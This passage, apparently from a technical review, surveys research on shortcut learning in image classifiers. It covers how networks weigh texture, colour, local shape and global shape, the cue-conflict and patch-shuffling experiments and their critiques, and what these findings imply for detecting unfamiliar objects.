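In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 pictures, each showing one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on subsets in which two of these properties always went together. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so that either shape or colour alone was enough to identify the label.

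They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to read shape, colour or texture from the network's internal values, using pictures in which the three properties varied independently. When two properties had gone together in training, colour was much easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture. In some layers, the less decodable property was harder to decode than it had been before training, so training had partly removed a cue that predicted the label perfectly.

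The models relied more on shape than on texture here, the reverse of the furry-animal example. The ranking matched how easily a decoder could extract each property from an untrained network, with colour the easiest and texture the hardest.

A decoder shows what information a network has kept, but the network's answers may not depend on that information. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) examined the answers directly. They used pictures of simple figures, such as triangles and squares, on a black background. In training, each of three classes had its own colour, size, shape and orientation. The test pictures mixed these properties, so a figure might have the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3. The class the network chose would show which cue it had used.

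A fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer all used colour, and their answers matched it on nearly 100% of the test pictures. When the researchers scored the same answers against each of the other cues, the fully connected network and the transformer got 33.3%, which is chance. The ResNet-20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order.

Scimeca and colleagues attributed the ranking to the complexity of each cue, which they estimated from the smallest ResNet that could learn it. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. They also disturbed the weights of networks that already relied on a particular cue, then resumed training. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while those that had used another cue drifted towards colour.

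Their experiment didn't include texture, and such a test can rank only the cues its designers thought of. When the researchers repeated it with photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age. But none of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so the networks were probably also using a cue that nobody had labelled.

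### Separating predictivity from availability

A network may rely more on an easy cue than on a harder one that is more reliable. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used lists of 32 binary digits containing an easy cue, which a single linear layer could extract, and a harder one based on the XOR rule. The harder cue was right 90% of the time, but the network already relied more on the easy cue when that cue was right only 80% of the time.

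Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built data in which they could adjust ease and reliability separately. They called a cue's reliability its predictivity, and the ease of extracting it its availability. They made each example as follows:

1. Choose a label y, which is +1 or −1.
2. Draw two numbers, a shortcut cue and a core cue, from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The curves are centred at yμₛ for the shortcut and yμ꜀ for the core cue. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, and the cue's predictivity is how often that guess is right. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85.
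3. Multiply each number by an amplification factor, place it along its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and add the two results. The network receives only the sum.

Amplifying a cue makes it more available but not more predictive, because multiplying a number by 64 doesn't change its sign. In separate experiments, the researchers made a cue less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers, which the network then had to undo.

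The researchers measured which cue a trained network used by giving it 900 test points that evenly covered the combinations of the shortcut and the core cue. If the network's decisions match the sign of the shortcut on 90% of the points and the sign of the core cue on 60%, its reliance on the shortcut is (2 × 0.9 − 1) − (2 × 0.6 − 1), or 0.6. The scale runs from −1 for a network that uses only the core cue to 1 for one that uses only the shortcut.

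Some reliance on a less predictive cue can be sensible, because two imperfect cues may be better than one. The researchers therefore subtracted an optimal classifier's reliance on that cue from the model's, and called the difference the shortcut bias. They found the optimal classifier by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two bell-shaped clouds of points.

Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's, so a positive bias means that the network uses the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but the core cue may still have more influence. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and the correlation of 0.6 used in the main experiments, the optimal classifier gives the shortcut only about 0.4 times the weight of the core cue and has a reliance of about −0.67. A network that used both cues equally would have a reliance of 0 and therefore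 a shortcut bias of 0.67.

### When availability outweighs predictivity

The main experiments used an eight-layer fully connected network and a core cue with a predictivity of 0.9. When the cues were equally predictive, the network favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, it could favour the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut than shallower ones trained on the same data, in which the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was 64 times as strong as the core cue. Networks with nonlinear units were also more biased than linear ones. Networks preferred cues that had passed through fewer random layers.

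Hermann and colleagues then replaced the two numbers with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours represented the values of the two cues. Making the circle larger increased a ResNet-18's bias towards it. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the bias remained even if the circle was less predictive than the square. Lim and colleagues found a similar effect of size in handwritten digits with a patch in the corner. Their measure of the patch's availability rose as the patch grew from one pixel to 7 by 7 pixels.

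These results suggest that fur might be highly available because it covers most of an animal, while the outline occupies a narrow strip. But the circle was a patch of plain colour, not a texture, so these experiments don't show how much the area of a texture matters.

The researchers also tested more natural pictures from Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the birds, removing parts of the background or turning it grey all made the networks rely more on the bird. This is good evidence that the availability of a background affects what a network learns from realistic pictures, although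 a background, unlike fur, isn't part of the animal.

### Why a linear network counts as unbiased

Hermann and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, has an availability bias, while a linear network does not. Their theorem uses a narrower meaning of "bias", so it does not contradict the linear calculation in which fur contributed nine times as much as shape.

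The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, so it assumes a very wide network. It also assumes that the examples of each class lie close together. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amplifications of the two cues, and μ₁ and μ₂ the centres that set their predictivities. In the linear case, the kernel has only one eigenfunction that matters, and the trained network's output is proportional to

a₁μ₁x₁ + a₂μ₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the amplified inputs. To test for bias, the researchers slightly rescale one cue and measure how closely the new output function matches the old one, ignoring its overall size. The network is biased if it is more sensitive to rescaling the more available cue. In their formula, rescaling either cue only multiplies the single eigenfunction by a constant. The match stays perfect in both cases, so the two sensitivities are equal because both are zero.

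The kernel of the ReLU network, which they approximate with a quadratic function, has two eigenfunctions that matter. One is the same linear function, and the other is curved. Rescaling a cue changes the balance between them, so the match is no longer perfect. The difference between the two sensitivities has the same sign as

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

The network is therefore more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification and μ. If the cues are equally predictive, the more available cue always has the larger product. If their predictivities are 0.85 and 0.9, the network favors the less predictive cue once its amplification is only about 1.24 times that of the other. The theorem predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size, because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the match.

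An "unbiased" linear network can still give most of its weight to one cue. In the earlier cat example, where the inputs are 3 for fur and 1 for shape, the linear formula gives the same 9:1 split.

The linear networks did well for a different reason. The researchers trained them with squared-error loss, and for two equally common classes, the linear classifier with the lowest squared error is the same as the optimal classifier used for comparison. A linear network that finishes training must therefore have a bias of about zero. It can reach the optimum because the two cues are wrong on different examples, and those examples determine how much weight each cue should get. If a cue is made ten times as strong, its best weight becomes a tenth as large.

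When two cues are perfectly redundant, as fur and shape are in the furry-animal example, the training data don't determine how to divide the weight between them, and gradient descent starting from zero weights favours the stronger cue. The experiments with imperfect cues therefore don't show that a linear classifier would detect an unfamiliar shape.

Both Puli and colleagues and Lim and colleagues showed that linear models can also rely on shortcuts when the cues are not redundant. In Lim and colleagues' theory, the best linear fit favours the shortcut, so a measure that subtracts that fit would not count this preference as bias. They also called the assumption of tight clusters "somewhat risky", because examples in real datasets are widely scattered.

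### Making texture a less reliable cue

If the shortcut is sometimes wrong, a network with enough data can eventually learn the better cue. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on lists of +1s and −1s. In one set-up, the label was the product of ten inputs, and the shortcut was the product of four others. The researchers supplied fresh examples throughout training, so the networks could not memorise the cases where the shortcut failed. The networks took longer to learn the correct rule when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable, but they eventually learned it perfectly even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. One group of units went on computing the shortcut while another group learned the correct rule.

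Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested texture as a cue by blending a texture into each photograph in CIFAR-10. Each of the ten classes had its own texture, and the researchers varied the match probability, which is how often a picture carried the texture of its own class. Texture is useless as a cue at a match probability of 0.10 and perfect at 1.00. In the test pictures, the object and the texture always belonged to different classes.

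The researchers trained two convolutional networks end to end. In a separate experiment, they trained only a final classifier on each of seven fixed sets of features, six from pretrained networks and one of raw pixels. The table gives the average shares of test images that the classifiers labelled by object and by texture.

| Match probability | Fixed features: object / texture | Whole network: object / texture | Whole network after one more epoch with a predictive texture: object / texture |
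|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56.9% / 4.9% | 30.5% / 6.8% | 4.7% / 82.7% |
| 0.50 | 50.8% / 18.3% | 15.4% / 55.8% | 0.6% / 98.1% |
| 0.75 | 44.9% / 29.3% | 8.8% / 74.7% | 0.2% / 99.4% |
| 1.00 | 11.4% / 85.5% | 0.0% / 100.0% | 0.0% / 100.0% |

The experiment in the bottom row is the closest to the furry-animal example, because both the object and the texture predicted the label perfectly in training. The networks trained from start to finish did not use the object at all.

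Classifiers relied less on texture when it did not always match the object's class. If it matches with probability 0.75, texture supplies about 1.7 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten classes, so a classifier has to get the rest from the object. Degrading the pictures did not have the same benefit. With fixed features, classifiers trained on degraded pictures whose texture perfectly predicted the class labelled only 5.6% of the test pictures by object.

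The benefit of an unreliable texture disappeared quickly. The researchers trained the networks for one more epoch, or pass through the training set, on pictures in which texture was a strong cue (last column). Even the networks that had started with a useless texture then labelled 82.7% of the test pictures by texture. After 48 such epochs, every network relied on texture for all of them. Park and colleagues concluded that developers have to keep the shortcut unreliable throughout training. In the experiment with fixed features, their word "early" refers only to the training of the final classifier, since the features already existed.

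### Why the preferred cue depends on the pictures

In these experiments, classifiers relied more on texture than on the object, whereas in those of Hermann and Lampinen they relied more on shape than on texture. Much of the difference is probably due to the images. Hermann and Lampinen used ten simple shapes and rotated the textures, which made shape relatively easy to recognise and texture relatively hard. Park and colleagues added textures specific to each class to tiny photographs of objects such as cats and trucks, which are much harder to recognise than triangles.

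The classifiers also labelled fewer pictures by object when the texture was stronger. With fixed features and a perfectly predictive texture, they did so for 28.2% of the test pictures when the texture made up 15% of the blend, but only 7.8% when it made up half.

These experiments can show that making a texture more predictive causes a network to rely on it more, because the researchers change the texture's reliability without changing the objects. But the researchers also choose how reliable and how visible the texture is, so the results can't show how often this happens with natural photographs. Park and colleagues state that their overlays are not evidence of shortcuts that occur naturally in CIFAR-10. In an ordinary collection of photographs, several species may have similar fur, and colour and background provide further cues.

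### Where shortcuts arise inside a network

A network that labels pictures by a shortcut may still represent information about the object, which a novelty detector could use. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied which layers are responsible for a shortcut. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture. The digit was random in the clean training set. In the skewed set, it was chosen to indicate the class in 127 of every 128 pictures and was random in the rest. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on each set and tested both networks on clean pictures. The error rate was 4.3% after clean training and 25.3% after skewed training.

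To trace this difference, they divided the network into six blocks and built two kinds of hybrid:

- To measure how much the early blocks encode the shortcut, they combined early blocks trained on clean pictures with later blocks trained on skewed ones. If the hybrid makes fewer errors than the fully skewed network, the skewed early blocks must have been helping the later ones to use the shortcut.
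- To measure how much the early blocks forget the core cue, they combined early blocks trained on skewed pictures with later blocks trained on clean ones. If the hybrid makes more errors than the fully clean network, the skewed early blocks have lost something useful about the objects.

The researchers trained the blocks of each hybrid in parallel, so that the later blocks could adapt gradually to the earlier ones. Adding one block at a time let them estimate how much of the damage each block caused.

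In the ResNet-18, the third, fourth and fifth blocks accounted for 87% of the encoding. The final layer accounted for almost none of the encoding but 76% of the forgetting. Across three image datasets and four network architectures, its share of the forgetting ranged from 67% to 88%. Tsoy and Konstantinov concluded that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deeper layers mostly forget the core cue.

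"Shallow" only loosely describes where the networks encoded these shortcuts. A vision transformer encoded the digit mainly in its second and third blocks, but the convolutional networks encoded it mainly in their middle or later blocks. In photographs of faces, where gender was a shortcut for hair colour, the fifth of the six blocks contributed most in all four designs.

"Forgetting" can also be misleading, because the final layer is only a linear classifier on top of the representation. Its 76% share means that training that layer alone on clean pictures removes most of the extra errors. Based on the published shares, the ResNet-18's error rate would fall from 25.3% to about 9%. The representation therefore still contained much of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the final layer wasn't using it.

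The Mahalanobis score could use that information, but these networks had learned about objects from ImageNet before they were trained on images with the shortcut. A network trained from scratch with a perfectly reliable shortcut may never learn much about shape.

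## Tests on photographs: do classifiers rely on texture or shape?

Researchers have also tested networks on photographs of real objects, altered so that shape and texture conflict or one of them is missing. The best-known example shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 labelled the image an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%, and none of its three most likely labels was a cat of any kind.

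### Photographs with conflicting cues

Geirhos and colleagues made the picture for their 2018 paper on texture bias. They used style transfer, in which a program adjusts a picture until it has the layout of one photograph and the surface patterns of another. They took the layouts from 160 photographs of objects in 16 categories, such as bears, bottles and cats, and the surface patterns from 48 texture pictures. The texture pictures for animals were close-ups of skin or fur, and those for man-made things often showed many objects of the same kind. The researchers used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, and combined them into 1,280 conflict pictures.

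People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Here nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ is the number that match the texture. People scored 95.9%. Among the networks, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

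The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, which are common. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested another ResNet-50 on the same kind of pictures. It gave the shape's category for 11.7% of them and the texture's category for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%. It assigned the other 40% to unrelated categories.

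The cat with elephant skin is also a small test of novelty detection, since it belongs to no known class. The network's top probability for it was 63.9%, only slightly lower than the 71.1% it gave to "tabby cat" for the unaltered photograph. A detector based on MSP would struggle to tell the two images apart. However, this is a single picture, and Geirhos and colleagues weren't testing detectors.

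### What a network can recognise from small patches

Fur can work as a shortcut only if it is enough to tell the known classes apart. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested a related idea with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that process a picture through small square windows and never process the whole object at once. The network computes a score for every class from each window, then averages the scores over all the windows to get the logits. The average doesn't depend on where the windows are, so the arrangement of the parts cannot affect the answer.

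A network that classified ImageNet pictures using windows 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of the picture, had the right label among its top five for 87.6% of pictures. With 17-pixel windows, top-five accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Geirhos and colleagues reported 70.0% for 9-pixel windows and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Most ImageNet pictures therefore contain enough local evidence for a network to classify them without the object's outline.

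A 33-pixel window can hold local shapes, such as beaks, eyes and fingers, as well as texture, although researchers often cite BagNets as evidence that texture is enough. Brendel and Bethge looked at the windows that contributed most to each class. These showed beaks for flamingos, lettering for book jackets, and eyes and legs for animals. The network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

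The smallest windows probably hold mainly texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets on ImageNet images they had redrawn in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface patterns no longer indicated the class. Top-5 accuracy was 10.0% with 9-pixel windows, 48.9% with 33-pixel windows, and 79.0% for the full ResNet-50. The larger windows must have contained some useful contours that survived the repainting. However, repainting can damage small contours, so the test doesn't fully separate the effects of texture and local shape.

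To test whether ordinary networks work like BagNets, Brendel and Bethge greyed out several widely spaced patches of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up exactly to the combined effect. In VGG-16, the sum was close to the combined effect when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but it was less close in deeper and more accurate networks. VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when a texture-synthesis program scrambled the parts of the pictures. The program doesn't work for ResNets, so this result may not apply to them.

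### How training affects the preference

Networks can learn to classify by shape. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters built from small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The researchers concluded that texture bias comes mostly from training on ImageNet, not from the design of convolutional networks.

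One cause of the reliance on texture was random cropping, a routine step in which the training program cuts out part of each picture and enlarges it. The crop can be as small as 8% of the picture, which often removes the outline of the object but leaves its texture. Using only central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. When the researchers instead used random crops of at least 64% of the picture, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer, shape bias rose to 62.2%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

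Hermann and colleagues found that the later layers of these networks contained more shape information than the networks used to classify images.

### Objections to the conflict pictures

Burgert and colleagues raised three objections to the original experiment. First, the texture pictures also carried colour and local shape, so a network that answered "chair" might have recognised pieces of chairs rather than a surface pattern. Second, style transfer spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

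Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged that their textures could contain local shapes. The objection applies more to some categories than others, because a close-up of elephant skin contains few recognisable parts, while a texture built from clocks contains many.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the conflict pictures are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all of ImageNet's classes, they identified the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. Limiting them to the experiment's categories raised the figures to 20% and 30%, partly by excluding classes they had scored higher. People also had trouble with the textures, and their agreement about them was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

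The "shape" in these pictures may also consist mostly of local features. Across the categories, networks' success at recognising this shape was related to their success with edge drawings but not with silhouettes. A high shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network uses an object's overall form.

Another problem is that shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues replaced it with separate scores for shape and texture, based on how highly the network ranks the correct label among all its classes. First place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100, and each score is the average over all pictures. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores.

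The researchers also built a new set of pictures, with ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this set and 0.77 on the older pictures. The new figure indicates that the network can use both cues when they are clear, but it doesn't show which one the network would use for a cat, whose coat and shape are both distinctive. The figure also depends on which categories the researchers chose for each cue.

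### Removing one cue at a time

A network that favours one cue can still classify accurately without it. For example, it might label every image containing elephant skin as "elephant", yet still recognise most elephants after their skin texture has been smoothed away. Conflict pictures measure which cue the network favours. To measure how much ordinary recognition relies on each cue, Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and recorded the remaining accuracy.

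They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. To remove texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. They shuffled a 3-by-3 grid of squares to disrupt global shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. Twenty people classified the same pictures by choosing from a list of words instead of icons. A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

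| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The first four rows show people and convolutional networks. The last three rows show vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information from distant patches. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions.

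Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy the most by far. Shuffling the squares of a 6-by-6 grid leaves the texture inside each square intact, so if a standard ResNet-50 needed only fur to recognise a cat, it should have kept most of its accuracy, but it kept 28%. This is the strongest evidence against the simplest version of the furry-animal example, in which the network uses only fur.

By contrast, the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the researchers disrupted global shape by rearranging each photograph in nine large pieces. People kept even more of theirs, but they can also see that a photograph is scrambled. A detector based on MSP uses only the classifier's highest probability, and in most cases the probability of the correct category stayed above 0.5.

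The 28% figure may exaggerate the importance of local shape, because shuffling creates artificial edges where the squares meet. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so a 6-by-6 grid has squares about 37 pixels wide. Only about 2% of 33-pixel windows fit inside a single square, so even a BagNet with windows that small would have seams in nearly all of them. Burgert and colleagues acknowledged that such artefacts could affect the results, and that modern training may include alterations similar to the ones in the test.

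### Comparing equal amounts of damage

The filter and the shuffling also differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a typical setting of the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Networks may have lost more accuracy without local shape partly because the shuffle removed more shape than the filter removed texture.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by measuring how much each alteration damages the information that separates the categories. They described every picture using a fixed set of hand-designed pattern measurements. In these measurements, they found the directions that best separate the 16 categories of unaltered pictures. They then calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread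 within them, before and after each alteration:

damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

If blurring lowers J from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to reduce texture and smoothly warped them to distort shape. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. The researchers concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

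The two studies disrupted shape in different ways. Warping bends a cat's ear but leaves it in one piece, while a fine shuffle cuts it up. A network that relies on ears and paws could therefore classify warped pictures correctly but fail on shuffled ones. Blur removes fine contours as well as fur. The researchers fitted the damage index's directions to the same 800 pictures they used as the undamaged reference, so the categories may look better separated in those pictures than in new ones. This could make small alterations seem more harmful than they are.

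Standard convolutional networks clearly use both texture and local shape. Which one they rely on more depends on how the experimenter removes each. Neither study gives strong evidence that they rely on an object's overall shape.

### Textures in unaltered photographs

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for textures already present in unaltered photographs. They first gave a network computer-generated pictures of 56 kinds of texture and recorded which objects it predicted. The network assigned an object label with more than 96% confidence to over 25,000 of these pictures, although they showed only a surface. A texture alone can therefore produce a probability high enough for an MSP detector to classify the image as familiar.

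The researchers then assigned each ordinary photograph the texture that typically drew the most similar answers from the network. Accuracy was up to 66% higher for photographs with the usual texture of their class than for those with another texture. In a collection of photographs known for causing confident mistakes, more than 90% had a texture that didn't match their true class.

These last two figures are hard to interpret because the researchers identified the texture from the network's outputs. If a network misclassifies a photograph as a honeycomb, the method will tend to assign it a honeycomb texture regardless of what caused the error. People choosing from four options agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed more than 90% of the time for "hairy" and "fluffy", so the method seems more reliable for fur than for most other surfaces.

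### Rearranging parts into a different object

Shuffling a picture shows whether a network can recognise an object without its overall form, but not whether it would notice if the same parts formed something else. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks notice this change in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. An image generator produced both pictures together, adjusting the pieces until each arrangement looked like its intended object.

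A network earns a point only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that looking at pieces or at the joins between them isn't enough. A standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and a vision transformer trained on ordinary labels scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that learned from pictures and text, scored 77.8%, although the two transformers were about equally accurate on ImageNet. DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, scored 61.1%.

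Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' representations of the pictures. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant had more similar representations when made from the same pieces than when made from different ones, even in the final layers. In EVA-CLIP, a large model trained with text, sharing pieces made no difference to similarity by the last layers, and two wolves made from different pieces had more similar representations than a wolf and an elephant made from the same ones. The Mahalanobis score may therefore place a new arrangement of familiar parts close to a known class in ResNet-50 and farther away in EVA-CLIP.

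Networks with a high shape bias didn't necessarily do well on the anagrams. Training on repainted pictures greatly increased shape bias but hardly changed the anagram score. The anagrams are the most direct test of overall form, but they look like simple black paintings on a grey background, so a network trained only on photographs may have failed on some of them because of their style.

### Transformers, generative classifiers and vision-language models

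Newer networks generally rely less on texture and local detail, but training often matters more than architecture. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 with modern training had nearly the same results as a basic vision transformer. Jiang and colleagues found that transformers usually kept more accuracy than convolutional networks on both blurred and warped images. According to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still mostly followed texture on a new set of small pictures whose shape and texture conflict, while networks trained with language guidance shifted towards shape.

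Kim and colleagues found no consistent shape preference in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, when they tested it on the older conflict pictures. With their own pictures, they found a clear preference for shape in every version of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 they tested. The more accurate versions were also better at using both cues, so a stronger response to shape doesn't mean that a model has stopped using texture.

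Generative classifiers, which learn what pictures of each class look like instead of only where the boundaries between classes lie, have often seemed more human in their use of shape. Wolff, Klein and colleagues, in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), traced much of this advantage to a resizing step that removes fine detail. Blurring pictures before giving them to ordinary classifiers such as CLIP had a similar effect, and halved the remaining gap between networks and people on a standard benchmark. Because blur weakens the texture in a picture, it can raise a network's shape score without changing what the network has learned.

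Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the architecture and data the same and changed only the training objective. Their networks learned from two quantities:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term on the right rewards a network for giving picture x the correct label y, as in ordinary training. The second rewards it for treating real pictures as more likely than artificial ones. As the researchers gave the second term more weight, shape bias increased, reaching about 0.7 in the best mixed networks. Their explanation is that local texture may be enough to predict a label, but a realistic picture also needs a coherent overall structure. Generative training may therefore have an effect beyond the resizing that Wolff and colleagues identified, although 0.7 is still well below the human score of about 0.96.

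Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, vary widely in how often they identify objects by coarse structure rather than fine detail. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another and asked what the result showed. People chose the object in the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B.

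Explicitly instructing Gemma-4-12B to use the coarse structure raised its figure only slightly, to 56.5%. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the information was hard to extract from the model's internal description of the picture, which limits what a prompt can do. Inputs trained for the purpose and added inside the image-processing part of the model worked much better.

Fine detail includes the edges of ears and eyes as well as fur, so this test doesn't directly compare texture with shape. In another test, the researchers combined the strengths of the wave patterns in one photograph with the positions of the wave patterns in another. The positions largely determine where edges appear. More than 99% of the time, all four models in the main comparison chose the object from the photograph that supplied the positions, and people did so 97.4% of the time. The models therefore depend heavily on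 where edges lie, even when they prefer fine detail to coarse structure.

### When texture defines the class

How much a classifier relies on each cue also depends on the kind of picture. Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests on image collections from several fields. For everyday photographs, including a collection of cat and dog breeds, disrupting local shape reduced performance the most, and smoothing the texture had little effect. Networks for medical pictures depended more on colour, which can be important in diagnosing skin or tissue conditions. Networks for aerial and satellite pictures relied the most on texture, probably because fields and residential areas are repeating patterns with no fixed outline.

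Smoothing the coats in pictures of cats and dogs barely affected accuracy. This fits poorly with the furry-animal example, because if breeds differ in their coats, a network might be expected to use those differences. However, the filter only weakens texture, and it left shape and large patches of colour in the pictures.

Even when texture defines the classes, networks may not use the most informative part of it. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines tissue slides, textiles, types of ground and other pictures in which the overall outline matters little. The researchers split each picture into wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. They removed different parts of this range from both the training and test pictures, and trained a new network each time.

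Networks trained on the full pictures made most of their decisions from a few of the patterns that vary most slowly across the image, which mainly carry shading and camera effects. Removing those patterns raised accuracy on new pictures from the same source by up to 10%. The networks had relied on the easier cue even though the finer detail was a better guide. On CIFAR-10, which contains everyday objects, accuracy rose by only 0.6%.

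Adding artificial fog, which changes the slow patterns, reduced accuracy by up to 70% in some of these collections. Training without the slow patterns recovered up to 40%. Some large pretrained models had the same weakness, including models built for tissue slides.

Şirin and colleagues call this a shortcut, but unlike relying on fur, relying on shading lowered the score even on the ordinary test set. The results suggest that a network for tissue slides might accept an unfamiliar kind of tissue because its overall shading is familiar, even if its fine texture is new. The researchers didn't test new classes, so this remains a prediction.

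Şirin and colleagues found that removing fine detail from both the training and test pictures made little difference to accuracy. This also doesn't fit easily with Burgert and colleagues' finding that smoothing hurts the performance of networks for satellite pictures. Şirin and colleagues' networks could adapt to the missing detail during training, whereas Burgert and colleagues smoothed pictures only after training. The two studies also used different image collections and resolutions.

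### An unfamiliar animal with familiar parts

A standard photograph classifier may recognise a cat by its fur together with its ears, eyes and paws, and make little use of how these parts fit together. Fur alone probably isn't enough, since the classifier fails on most shuffled pictures in which the fur is intact.

The consequence is easy to calculate for a BagNet. Suppose one classifies images as cat, frog or snake, and divides a photograph of a cat into 100 windows. Sixty show fur, and each gives "cat" a score of 6. Ten show eyes, ears or paws, and each gives "cat" a score of 14. The other 30 show background and give it 0. The average is (360 + 140)/100, or 5. If the scores for frog and snake are 0, the probability of "cat" is 0.987. The table shows the results for other animals if their unfamiliar parts give all three classes a score of 0.

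| Animal | Logit for "cat" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5.0 | 0.987 |
| A cat's fur, eyes, ears and paws on a body of a different form | 5.0 | 0.987 |
| A cat's fur, with unfamiliar eyes, ears and paws | 3.6 | 0.948 |
| A cat's eyes, ears and paws, with unfamiliar skin | 1.4 | 0.670 |

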